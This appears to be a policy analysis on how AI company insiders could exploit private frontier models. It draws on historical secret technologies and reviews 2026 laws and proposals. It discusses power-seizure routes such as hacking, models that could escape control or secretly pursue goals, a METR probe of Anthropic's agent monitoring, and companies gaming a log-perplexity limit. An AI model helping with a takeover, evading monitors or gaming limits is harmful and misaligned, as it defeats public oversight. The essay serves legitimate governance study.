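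The need for other people's cooperation is harder to avoid. Davidson told AXRP about a military coup in Ghana whose leaders could not run the country because so many people opposed them, and who eventually gave up power. AI might replace an official who processes tax forms, but it can't replace the voters a leader needs or a foreign government that refuses to recognise that leader.

Legitimacy makes cooperation easier to get, because people often obey someone they believe has the right to give orders. Davidson thinks even a president with an army of loyal robots would avoid using more force than necessary, since it would be useful if people continued to see the government as legitimate. The chief executive of an AI company would begin with less legitimacy, because the law gives them authority over the company's staff and products but none over soldiers or citizens.

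### The risk of being noticed

Someone who uses a private model for an illegitimate purpose has to stop others from finding out, and getting past the other bottlenecks makes this harder. Sellers see large orders for chips, neighbours see factories, and employees talk. Suppose that each person who knows about a plan has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that it stays secret is

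0.98^n

If each person involved in a secret plan independently had a 2% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), the chance that none of them would do so is 82% with 10 people but only 13% with 100. AI that could do the work of the other 90 would therefore make the plan much safer for its leader, as well as cheaper. However, the AI's logs could still expose the plan unless the leader could delete them.

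### What the averages leave out

People who fear insider advantage can reply that studies of ordinary firms are little guide to what a small group with one aim could do. Most firms have old systems, cautious managers and customers who expect reliable products. A group trying to break into one network needs no customers and can fail hundreds of times if one attempt succeeds. In McKinsey's survey, about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their organisation's earnings to AI and called its effect significant. These exceptions are not visible in an average, and an AI company's best researchers may be more exceptional still.

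This is a good reason not to apply the 30% increase in releases to a hacker or a trader. The studies also compare people who use AI with people who don't, or with the same people before they started. Insiders have to do better than people who already use a good public model, so their advantage should usually be smaller. A small group may also lack the money, equipment and contacts that let a large firm profit from a good idea.

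Better AI may remove the bottlenecks that consist of human labour, such as reviewing code or operating laboratory equipment, once it does the work well enough. It can't so easily remove those that depend on other people's consent or on processes that take a fixed time, such as elections and long-term drug trials. Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about this second group. Forethought's worst scenarios require AI to get around these bottlenecks, for example by giving a leader enough force to ignore other people's refusal.

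### Which routes pass the fewest bottlenecks

The table ranks eight routes from a private capability to money, influence or force. It counts a bottleneck only if it would seriously limit the insider best placed to take that route. The counts are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Route | Bottlenecks in the way | Number | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking to steal secrets or disrupt a network | Being noticed | 1 | Competent security teams reliably stop the best private models |
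| Betting on foreknowledge | Capital, being noticed | 2 | Employers and markets catch most insiders who bet |
| Advising someone who already has power | Data, cooperation | 2 | In a trial, leaders with a better model make clearly better decisions |
| Speeding up a company's AI research | Computing power, capital, experiments, organisational change | 4 | Progress accelerates sharply without more chips |
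| Winning an election by messaging voters | Capital, data, cooperation, being noticed | 4 | Far more than 1% of the people contacted talk to the chatbot |
| Selling a new drug | Capital, physical production, experiments, data, regulation, organisational change, cooperation | 7 | AI predicts the results of drug trials well enough for regulators to shorten them |
| Taking over a state through its army's AI | Physical production, experiments, regulation, organisational change, cooperation, legitimacy, being noticed | 7 | The army widely deploys autonomous weapons |
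| Building a private army | Computing power, capital, physical production, experiments, data, cooperation, legitimacy, being noticed | 8 | Factories can make weapons with almost no staff |

If an insider had a 70% chance of getting past each bottleneck, independently of the others, the chance of getting past all of them would be 24% for four bottlenecks and 6% for eight. Real bottlenecks vary in difficulty and are not independent. Detection alone could stop any hacker, while a billionaire might get past the bottlenecks of computing power, capital and physical production together.

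A single change could also move a route far up the table. Taking over a state through its army's AI ranks near the bottom mainly because most armies still depend on soldiers. If an army widely deployed autonomous weapons, the state would already have dealt with production, testing, approval and reorganisation. Someone who could hack the weapons would then face only the bottlenecks of cooperation, legitimacy and being noticed. This route would rank above speeding up AI research, even if private models had not improved.

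The routes with the fewest bottlenecks mostly offer smaller gains. A stolen file or a winning bet does not give anyone control of a country. But an insider could use one route to prepare for another. A chief executive who stole a rival's research could use it to speed up the company's own, then spend the profits on computing power, factories or a political campaign. Each step would take time and give others another chance to notice.

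## What earlier secret technologies and privileged information gave their holders

Governments and companies have had secret technological leads before, and historians can now read many of the records. These records show roughly how long each lead lasted, how it ended, what its holders gained and what limited the gain. Early access to news and political information gives a smaller version of the same advantage.

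### Reading Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with the Enigma machine. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, read more and more of it and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. The Germans did not find out during the war. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* credits the first public revelations to Gustave Bertrand and F. W. Winterbotham, former intelligence officers who published books in the 1970s.

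Hinsley (1992), who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history, describes how codebreaking helped the Allies in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. From March to June 1941, German submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. The British then began reading the German navy's messages almost as soon as it sent them, and steered convoys away from the submarines. Losses fell to 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites an estimate that this saved about 350 ships. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies had located the 58 German divisions in the west with only two significant mistakes.

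Hinsley thinks that without Ultra the Allies might have had to postpone the landings until 1946, though he admits that this kind of estimate is speculative and rejects the claim that Ultra won the war.

Ultra began to help only in the spring of 1941, about a year after regular decrypts started, partly because the British at first had no secure way to use the decrypts. In May 1941 the British knew the German plan for invading Crete and still lost the island. The German submarines in the Atlantic changed to a new key in 1942, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages until December. By March 1943 there were so many submarines that convoys could not avoid them all, even with the decrypts. The Germans also read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo for the first half of 1942, which helped them against the British in North Africa.

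### Two discoveries about encryption

In the 1960s armed forces struggled to distribute enough secret keys for their encrypted messages. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis, who worked for Britain's GCHQ, recalls proving in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His proof relied on tables far too large to build, but in November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the result. Anyone can use the result to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are very hard to work out from their product.

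This is now called public-key cryptography, and much of the internet's security depends on it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT described essentially Cocks's method in April 1977. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and almost three and a half on the method. According to NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the work at GCHQ, which officially disclosed it only in 1997.

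GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. In a December 1977 paper quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis wrote that the technique was only then "being considered for possible applications", and by that time it was public. Ellis's history deliberately leaves out particular uses, so the agency may have gained more than the documents show. But a way for strangers to communicate securely is most valuable when everyone uses it, which GCHQ could not allow while keeping it secret.

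IBM used its secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to strengthen a cipher. In this technique, an attacker gets a target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key by studying how the differences change. Coppersmith (1994) writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that his team at IBM knew the technique by 1974. They designed DES, which became an American national standard in 1977, to resist it. To break DES this way, an attacker would need the target to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen text. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the technique secret to protect the United States' lead in cryptography.

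Academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) showed that almost any change to DES's structure made it much weaker. They also used the technique against versions of other ciphers, including FEAL, which its Japanese designers had considered stronger than DES in several ways. Someone who knew the technique early could therefore have attacked ciphers that their designers thought were secure. It is not publicly known whether the NSA did so.

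Because DES was public, outsiders were able to work out several of IBM's design rules by studying the cipher. IBM kept the reason for the cipher's strength secret, and many people wrongly suspected that it was hiding a deliberate weakness.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. The historian Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes how the bombing of Hiroshima turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme. Stalin signed the decree for it two weeks after the bombing. The bombing had also shown that the weapon worked, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, counts this knowledge among the Soviet programme's greatest advantages. Soviet spies had also obtained details of the American design. Carnegie Corporation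 (1995) reports Holloway's view that espionage saved the Soviets months or even years.

The Americans expected their lead to last longer than it did. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin finds that people with the most access to secrets generally made the worst predictions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that a Soviet project working in complete secrecy would probably take 15 to 20 years. Several physicists with less access guessed five or six. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. The shortage did slow the Soviets down, but he had not expected Stalin to sacrifice so much of the civilian economy to overcome it.

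The CIA made a similar mistake. It learned that a German factory was sending the Soviets about 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal, but its analysts relied on their estimates of Soviet uranium ore instead. Five days before the Soviet test, they still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first bomb.

The American atomic monopoly was hard to use. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the stockpile at two bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

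Historians disagree about how far its nuclear monopoly let the United States coerce other countries. Some argue that the monopoly encouraged American leaders to confront the Soviet Union and helped cause the Cold War. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look weak. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that the monopoly helped restrain the Soviets. For example, they dropped their request to occupy part of Japan and did not escalate when the Americans got around their blockade of Berlin in 1948–49. But the bomb had not stopped them from starting the blockade, and there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin.

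Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to do something, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, gives success rates of 20% for nuclear states and 32% for the rest. Having nuclear weapons made no detectable difference even when the target had none. The reviewers in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-15*, praise the book but criticize it on different grounds. A study of threats can't count cases where a country gave way before being threatened, so nuclear weapons may have had more influence than these figures suggest.

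### Getting the news first

The banker Nathan Rothschild was in London when Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo on June 18, 1815. According to legend, he made a fortune from early news of the defeat. An antisemitic French pamphlet published in 1846 claimed that he watched the battle, crossed the Channel in a storm and made 20 million francs on the London stock exchange.

The Rothschild Archive contains better evidence of a smaller gain. About a month after the battle, one of the bank's agents wrote to Rothschild that he had heard Rothschild had "done well" from early news of the victory. The letter is hearsay and gives no amount. The official report reached London late on June 21, and historians disagree about whether Rothschild had the news a few hours earlier or almost two days earlier. Brian Cathcart, who wrote a book about how the news travelled, found that another man had also brought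 it to London before the official messenger. Niall Ferguson, who wrote a history of the bank, argues that the victory was at first bad for the Rothschilds, who had bought large amounts of gold because they expected a longer war.

Members of the United States Congress have a more lasting advantage, because they regularly learn about planned laws and government contracts before investors do. Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) found that a portfolio copying senators' share purchases between 1993 and 1998 would have beaten the market by 0.85 percentage points a month, or more than 10% a year. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2013) found that the portfolios of members of both chambers did 2–3% a year worse than the market from 2004 to 2008. Both studies could be right, since they cover different years and people, but they don't support the idea that privileged information reliably makes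 its holders rich.

An average could also hide large gains by a few people. In a 2025 working paper, Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou compared the investments of congressional leaders with those of similar members. The leaders' investments did about as well as the other members' before they became leaders, but far better afterwards. This could mean that information is worth most to people who also influence what happens next, although the study includes only a small number of leaders.

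### When using a secret gives it away

| Secret or information | Head start | How it ended | What the holders gained | What limited the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma decrypts | About five years of war | The war ended; former officers later revealed the secret | Fewer ships lost, better planning | Unreadable keys, too few forces |
| Public-key cryptography | 3.5–6 years | Rediscovery | Little that we know of | Worth most when everyone uses it |
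| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Rediscovery | A stronger cipher, perhaps attacks on others | DES was open to inspection |
| Atomic bomb | Four years | A Soviet programme, helped by spies | Confidence, some Soviet restraint | Few bombs, very costly to use |
| News of Waterloo | Hours to two days | Official report | Unknown, probably modest | Too little time, bets on a longer war |
| Congressional information | New information all the time | Each decision becomes public | Disputed | Members often invest badly |

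Someone who holds a secret has to decide whether each use is worth the risk of exposing it. Suppose that a use would bring a gain g and has a probability q of exposing the secret, and that the secret would be worth V in future if it stayed hidden. The use is worthwhile on average if

g > qV

If a secret will be worth $100 million and using it once has a 5% chance of exposing it, the holder should use it only for a gain of more than $5 million. If rivals are about to make the same discovery, so that the secret will soon be worth only $10 million, a gain of more than $500,000 is enough.

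Ultra's future value was enormous, but the British could have lost it if the Germans had suspected anything and changed their ciphers. Before attacking a supply convoy they had found through decrypts, the British therefore often sent an aircraft to fly within sight of it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. Hinsley says there is no substance to claims that Ultra was of any value during the German bombing campaign, so the popular story that Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to protect Ultra is probably false.

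The risk of exposing a secret depends on how its holders use it. Using Ultra to plan the Normandy landings was less likely to expose it than using it to sink a convoy, because the Germans could not see what the planners had read. Dropping the atomic bomb immediately revealed that such a weapon could be built, which was the most important fact about it.

An insider's private AI model may soon lose its value as a secret, because competitors will probably have something similar in a few months. The insider therefore has a reason to use the model quickly and less cautiously than the British used Ultra. A cyberattack that uses the model may also reveal only the flaw it exploits, and asking the model for advice reveals almost nothing.

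### How AI differs from these secrets

A frontier model has many more uses than any of these secrets. Enigma decrypts helped against a particular enemy, and only while the enemy kept using ciphers that the British could read. Someone with a private model could use it for hacking, research and negotiation, and switch to another use if one stopped working. Unlike an atomic bomb, the model can also help build its successor. These differences make insiders' possible gains larger than the historical cases suggest.

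A private lead in AI is also much shorter. Outsiders took more than three years to match GCHQ's practical method and four to match the bomb, while the longest known lag for a frontier model is about ten months. If AI insiders took as long as the British did to use a new capability well, the public would have an equally good model before the insiders were ready. But the British had to build a system for getting decrypts to commanders, whereas a model can attack a computer network within hours of finishing training.

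Another difference is that governments controlled most of these secrets and could imprison people for revealing them. AI companies rely mainly on contracts and security measures, their staff can move to competitors, and they usually want to sell what they build. They also don't have armies to act on good intelligence. IBM is the closest parallel because it was a private company that kept a discovery secret after talking to the government. An AI company could do the same with a new hacking technique or a better way to train models.

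The evidence about nuclear threats may not apply well to AI. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, threats work best when the country making them can seize what it wants and would suffer little for carrying them out. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, but hacking can sometimes meet both, since an attacker can steal data at little expense and without starting a war. A private AI model that can hack might therefore be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons, even though it is far less destructive.

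Staff at AI companies may repeat Groves's mistake of overestimating how long competitors will need to catch up. Gordin points out that people who forecast AI progress face a similar problem, because many organisations keep information private. Companies can also underestimate their lead. OpenAI reportedly thought competitors already knew about its early work on reasoning.

### Secrets that never came out

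Historians can study only the secrets that someone eventually revealed. Ellis explains that cryptographers' employers normally allow disclosure only when they can gain nothing more from secrecy. The record therefore leaves out discoveries that are still useful, and these may include some of the most valuable. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of, he refused to answer.

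A secret can also affect events without historians noticing. For almost thirty years after the Second World War, historians could not mention Ultra, so they described the fall in shipping losses in 1941 without giving the main reason for it. If a private model helped an AI company win a contract or defeat a bill, outsiders might similarly credit good lawyers or luck.

Some of the missing cases would point towards smaller gains, because organisations have little reason to publicise secrets that turned out to be useless, and historians have little reason to look for them. Public-key cryptography is famous because outsiders rediscovered it and made it important. If they had not, GCHQ's earlier, unused invention of it might still be unknown, and nobody would count it among the secrets that brought their holders almost nothing.

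## Proposals to limit internal-only use or widen access

Most AI laws impose their main duties when a company releases a model, so a company can avoid many of these duties by keeping the model in-house. Some proposals would make developers disclose more about their internal models. Others would limit how staff use these models or give selected outsiders access. Most of these proposals aim to prevent catastrophes and would reduce insiders' advantage only as a side effect.

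### The law in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of early December, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

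California's SB 53 requires a developer to post a report on its website before making a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Plural Policy notes that these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

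New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly identical provisions. In the European Union, companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to describe how they have used a model, including in developing and evaluating other models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company releases a model | Public report | Public report | Detailed report to regulators |
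| While a model stays in-house | Confidential quarterly risk summaries | Confidential quarterly risk summaries | General description of safety procedures |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2–15 days |

Under these rules, officials could learn about a private model that might escape control or help someone make a weapon, but a company does not have to report that its staff use the model to choose investments or prepare for meetings with ministers.

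A period of exclusive use can also start and end between quarterly reports. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company announced it. A six-week period that starts at a random point in a 13-week quarter has a 54% chance (7/13) of ending before the next report is due.

### How internal models can escape the rules

Kwon and Casper examined these laws as they stood in January 2026. California and New York require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how long staff have used the model, how many tasks it does or how much the company relies on it. A company could therefore describe months of daily use as development.

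Whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal models depends on several points of interpretation. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those built solely for scientific research. A model that speeds up work on commercial products probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. Under one of the Act's recitals, which help to interpret the law, a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, but nobody has tested the argument. If it is right, developers arguably owe regulators the detailed report for internal models too, but Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general description.

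An internal model can also change a lot between assessments. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model might be much more capable, but the company may not have to update its disclosures if it considers each change minor.

Regulators would find it hard to notice when a company's internal models bring it under the law. They usually need to know that the law covers a company before they can demand information from it, but here they may need that information to find out whether it does. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, although the register doesn't list their internal models. Neither New York nor California has an independent way to check the quarterly summaries. California protects some employees who report risks, while New York's law has no such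 protection.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing companies' duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or tasks that require access to sensitive systems. Another option is to apply the duties once the total computing power staff use to run a model passes a threshold. This is easier to check, but thousands of harmless tasks would count towards the threshold as much as a dangerous project would.

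One possible penalty for breaking rules on internal use could increase insiders' advantage. Regulators could stop a company from releasing models until it complied. The company would lose sales, but its staff would be the only people with the newest model unless regulators also restricted internal use.

### What Congress might add

Several federal proposals would go further than the state laws, but they treat internal models very differently.

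| Proposal | Does it cover a model used only in-house? | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Partly | The Energy Department could request code, training data and weights, but the ban on non-compliant models applies only to release |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Yes | The Commerce Secretary could suspend internal use in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown |
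| National AI Charter Act, an outline from October 2026 | Unclear | AI companies would need a federal charter, and high-risk systems would need approval before release |

The FRONTIER Act is the most direct attempt to regulate internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used internally. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and violations could cost $10 million a day.

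The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover an executive quietly using a private model to gain political influence.

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes unreleased models. It covers a system only if a company earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but that incident involved an unreleased model and began during a test, and the bill excludes both.

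Rules that require approval before release but not before internal use could increase insiders' advantage. If officials took three months to approve a model, its developer's staff could use it throughout that time. Delaying internal use as well would avoid this, but it would also delay any safety research that needed the model.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states, including California, from imposing new duties like those in SB 53.

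Democrats won both houses in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

### Telling outsiders more

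Disclosure reduces the advantage that insiders get from knowing what is coming, but does not let anyone else use the model. It mainly helps those who can act on the information, such as regulators, legislators and competitors.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. A private lead could grow fastest through this use of AI.

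Charnock and colleagues propose a more detailed list of disclosures about what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would publish a summary and share the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted reviewers.

They recommend that companies start with four disclosures:

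- how their internal models differ in ability from public ones
- what safeguards the internal models have
- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews

Only the first directly concerns insiders' advantage. The full list's questions about staff access are more relevant to misuse by insiders, but Charnock and colleagues left them off the priority list because their main concern is safety.

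Disclosure has risks. A detailed account of a company's safeguards could help a thief or a misbehaving model get past them. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could make competitors race to do the same. Companies might also avoid looking for problems they would have to report. Charnock and colleagues think redaction and secure channels can deal with most security risks, but accept that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports.

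Stix and colleagues make five recommendations to AI companies. Before using a model internally, a company would test whether the model secretly pursues its own goals. It would also set rules for who may use the model, with different levels of access, and create two bodies to oversee these decisions. It would give certain staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins, and it would plan with governments for emergencies.

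The early system card would reduce insiders' exclusive knowledge the most, because officials would learn about a model before ordinary staff used it. But the public and most competitors would still know nothing about it. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could reward companies for this openness with access to energy and better security, which might persuade them to take part without a law.

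Their recommended access rules would leave fewer employees able to steal or misuse a model. But unless the rules also bind executives, they could narrow access in the way Forethought fears.

Congress can get some of this information without passing a law. Wiblin suggests that committees ask company staff under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether their companies have hidden embarrassing safety results. A false answer under oath could be a crime, which gives testimony an advantage over voluntary reports. However, public testimony would also inform competitors and investors, so committees might need to hear the most sensitive evidence in private.

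### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works at a company for months can see a model before release, talk to the people building it and check whether written reports are accurate.

David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic was published on November 5, so it must have started in August or earlier, before Amodei's pledge. The study shows what this kind of access can produce, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has kept the pledge.

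Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, the clearest public step after the pledges. They agreed to hire outside auditors to check their internal controls, and to have a board committee read the audits and enforce any fixes. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

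The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require each of the biggest developers to hire a government-licensed organisation to scrutinise it, with access to unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

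Bogen, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testing alone can't change companies' behaviour. She also co-wrote a paper warning that companies could gain too much influence over their auditors, and that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss other harms. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities, for example, might have no reason to check whether executives had used the model against a political opponent.

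The evaluators also become insiders. They may learn launch dates or unpublished flaws, and someone could try to bribe them or hack their computers. A company should therefore restrict what they can take away and stop them from trading on what they learn. But if the company can decide what the evaluators publish, their access may do little to benefit outsiders.

### Delays and caps on internal use

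A waiting period reduces insiders' advantage only if it delays them more than the public. Suppose staff would normally use a model for 105 days before its release. If they have to wait 60 days and the release date stays the same, they have it to themselves for only 45 days. If the company also postpones the release by 60 days, they still have it to themselves for 105 days.

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to the use of much more capable models in AI research. It could stop a company from using a new model to increase its lead before anyone had tested it properly. But it would not necessarily stop staff from using the model for investment or political advice. Regulators would also need access to the company's records to tell when staff first used the model.

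A government could instead limit how long a company may use a model without offering an equally good one to outsiders. At the deadline, the company would have to release such a model or stop using its own. We know of no bill that would do this. Such a rule would directly limit insiders' head start, but it could push a company to release a dangerous hacking tool before defenders were ready.

An exception for dangerous models would reduce that risk, but companies could claim that their most profitable models were too dangerous to release, and regulators would need their own tests to check. A better exception might cover only the dangerous abilities. A company could then keep a model's best hacking abilities private while selling the model for other work, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done.

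### A common limit based on log-perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits to how advanced their models may become. OpenAI and its competitors would not go past a limit until they reached a particular safety milestone, such as finding a good replacement for monitoring models' chains of thought. The limits would be based on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on other measurements.

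He also wants companies to agree on how to test very advanced models by the time anyone first uses them, which could include internal use before a release.

Although he proposed the limits for safety, they could also close the gap between insiders and the public. If all companies stopped at the same limit and the public usually got equally good models four months after insiders, a four-month pause would close the gap. But the companies would have to release the models they already had. If they considered those models too dangerous to sell, insiders would keep their advantage for as long as the pause lasted.

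Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes its models look better at prediction than they are, because log-perplexity is an average over tokens. If a model gives a whole passage the probability P and splits it into N tokens, its score is

log-perplexity = −ln(P)/N

Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, P, so that −ln(P) is 760 for both. If OpenAI splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.76 per token. If Anthropic splits it into 1,200, its model scores 0.63, well below the range of 0.68–0.70 where Pachocki expects new abilities. These figures are invented, but they show how a limit of 0.70 could stop Anthropic's model and allow an equally good one from OpenAI.

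Dividing by the number of characters would fix this. On a 4,000-character passage, both models would then score 0.19. Three people at OpenAI replied that the adjustment was easy and that the company had not proposed a specific rule. Davidmanheim thinks competitors should not have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could deliberately worsen its score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do this, but replies that most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

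A limit on pretraining alone would also leave companies free to improve models through post-training, as OpenAI did with o1. They could keep discovering better training methods during a pause and use them when it ended. Stein-Perlman worries that if China stole these methods, the pause would probably end suddenly. He would rather limit computing power or delay the deployment of new models.

To enforce a common limit, evaluators would have to test every developer's models on the same text, because the models that mattered would be private and companies could not check them by watching each other's products. The evaluators would also have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it. American competition law might hinder such an agreement, since rivals would be agreeing on what not to build.

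### Sharing access without a general release

Forethought wants developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, such as a legislature, another developer and a research body. Unlike most of the safety proposals, this one is meant to address exclusive access. If an executive or a president used AI to plan a seizure of power, these parties could use equally good AI to investigate and respond.

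Access must go to more than one independent party. The 2025 federal bill would let the Energy Department request model weights, giving access to the executive branch, which already controls the army. Forethought fears that a head of state could misuse exclusive access to AI, so giving a model only to the president's officials could increase that danger.

Legislators have little independent access to unreleased models. More than two dozen members of the House have formed an AI caucus that plans to investigate incidents, but Lau and colleagues report that it will rely on members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. A committee with its own access could test a company's claims or use the models to analyse thousands of internal documents.

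If outsiders use the model on the developer's computers, they can't copy its weights, and the developer can spot misuse and cut off access. But the developer could also read a legislative committee's questions about the developer's conduct, or suspend the committee's access during an investigation. A copy on computers that the legislature controlled would give the committee more independence, but would also give thieves another target. Running that copy in a secure building without an internet connection would reduce the risk of theft, but would limit what the committee could do with it.

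Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it more extensive access than the American government has. This is a possibility rather than a documented theft, but it is a good reason to improve security before making more copies of the weights.

Courts and auditors usually need less access. A judge deciding whether an employee misused a model might need the model's logs and a few experiments run by an expert. An auditor might need records of every time the model was used without safeguards. Limiting access to a particular case reduces the danger of misuse, but this kind of access helps only after someone has noticed a possible problem.

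A law could require developers to share access, and courts could punish those that refuse. Voluntary arrangements are weaker because the company chooses its partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and can withdraw access.

### Public models and promises to release

A publicly owned model would give outsiders access that no private company could withdraw. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). To build a model that could compete with those of the frontier developers, a state would also need researchers, data and a lot of money.

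Since open-weight models are usually only a few months behind the frontier, a public model that was a year behind would hardly reduce insiders' advantage. It could still be useful to a court or public university that wanted a model whose training it could inspect. If the government released the weights, criminals could use the model without safeguards, but if it kept them private, officials would become a new group of insiders.

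Rep. Pramila Jayapal proposes public control of AI companies instead of public ownership of their models. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and its executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. The two directors might object if executives misused a private model, but only if they learned about it, and the public would not get access to the model any sooner.

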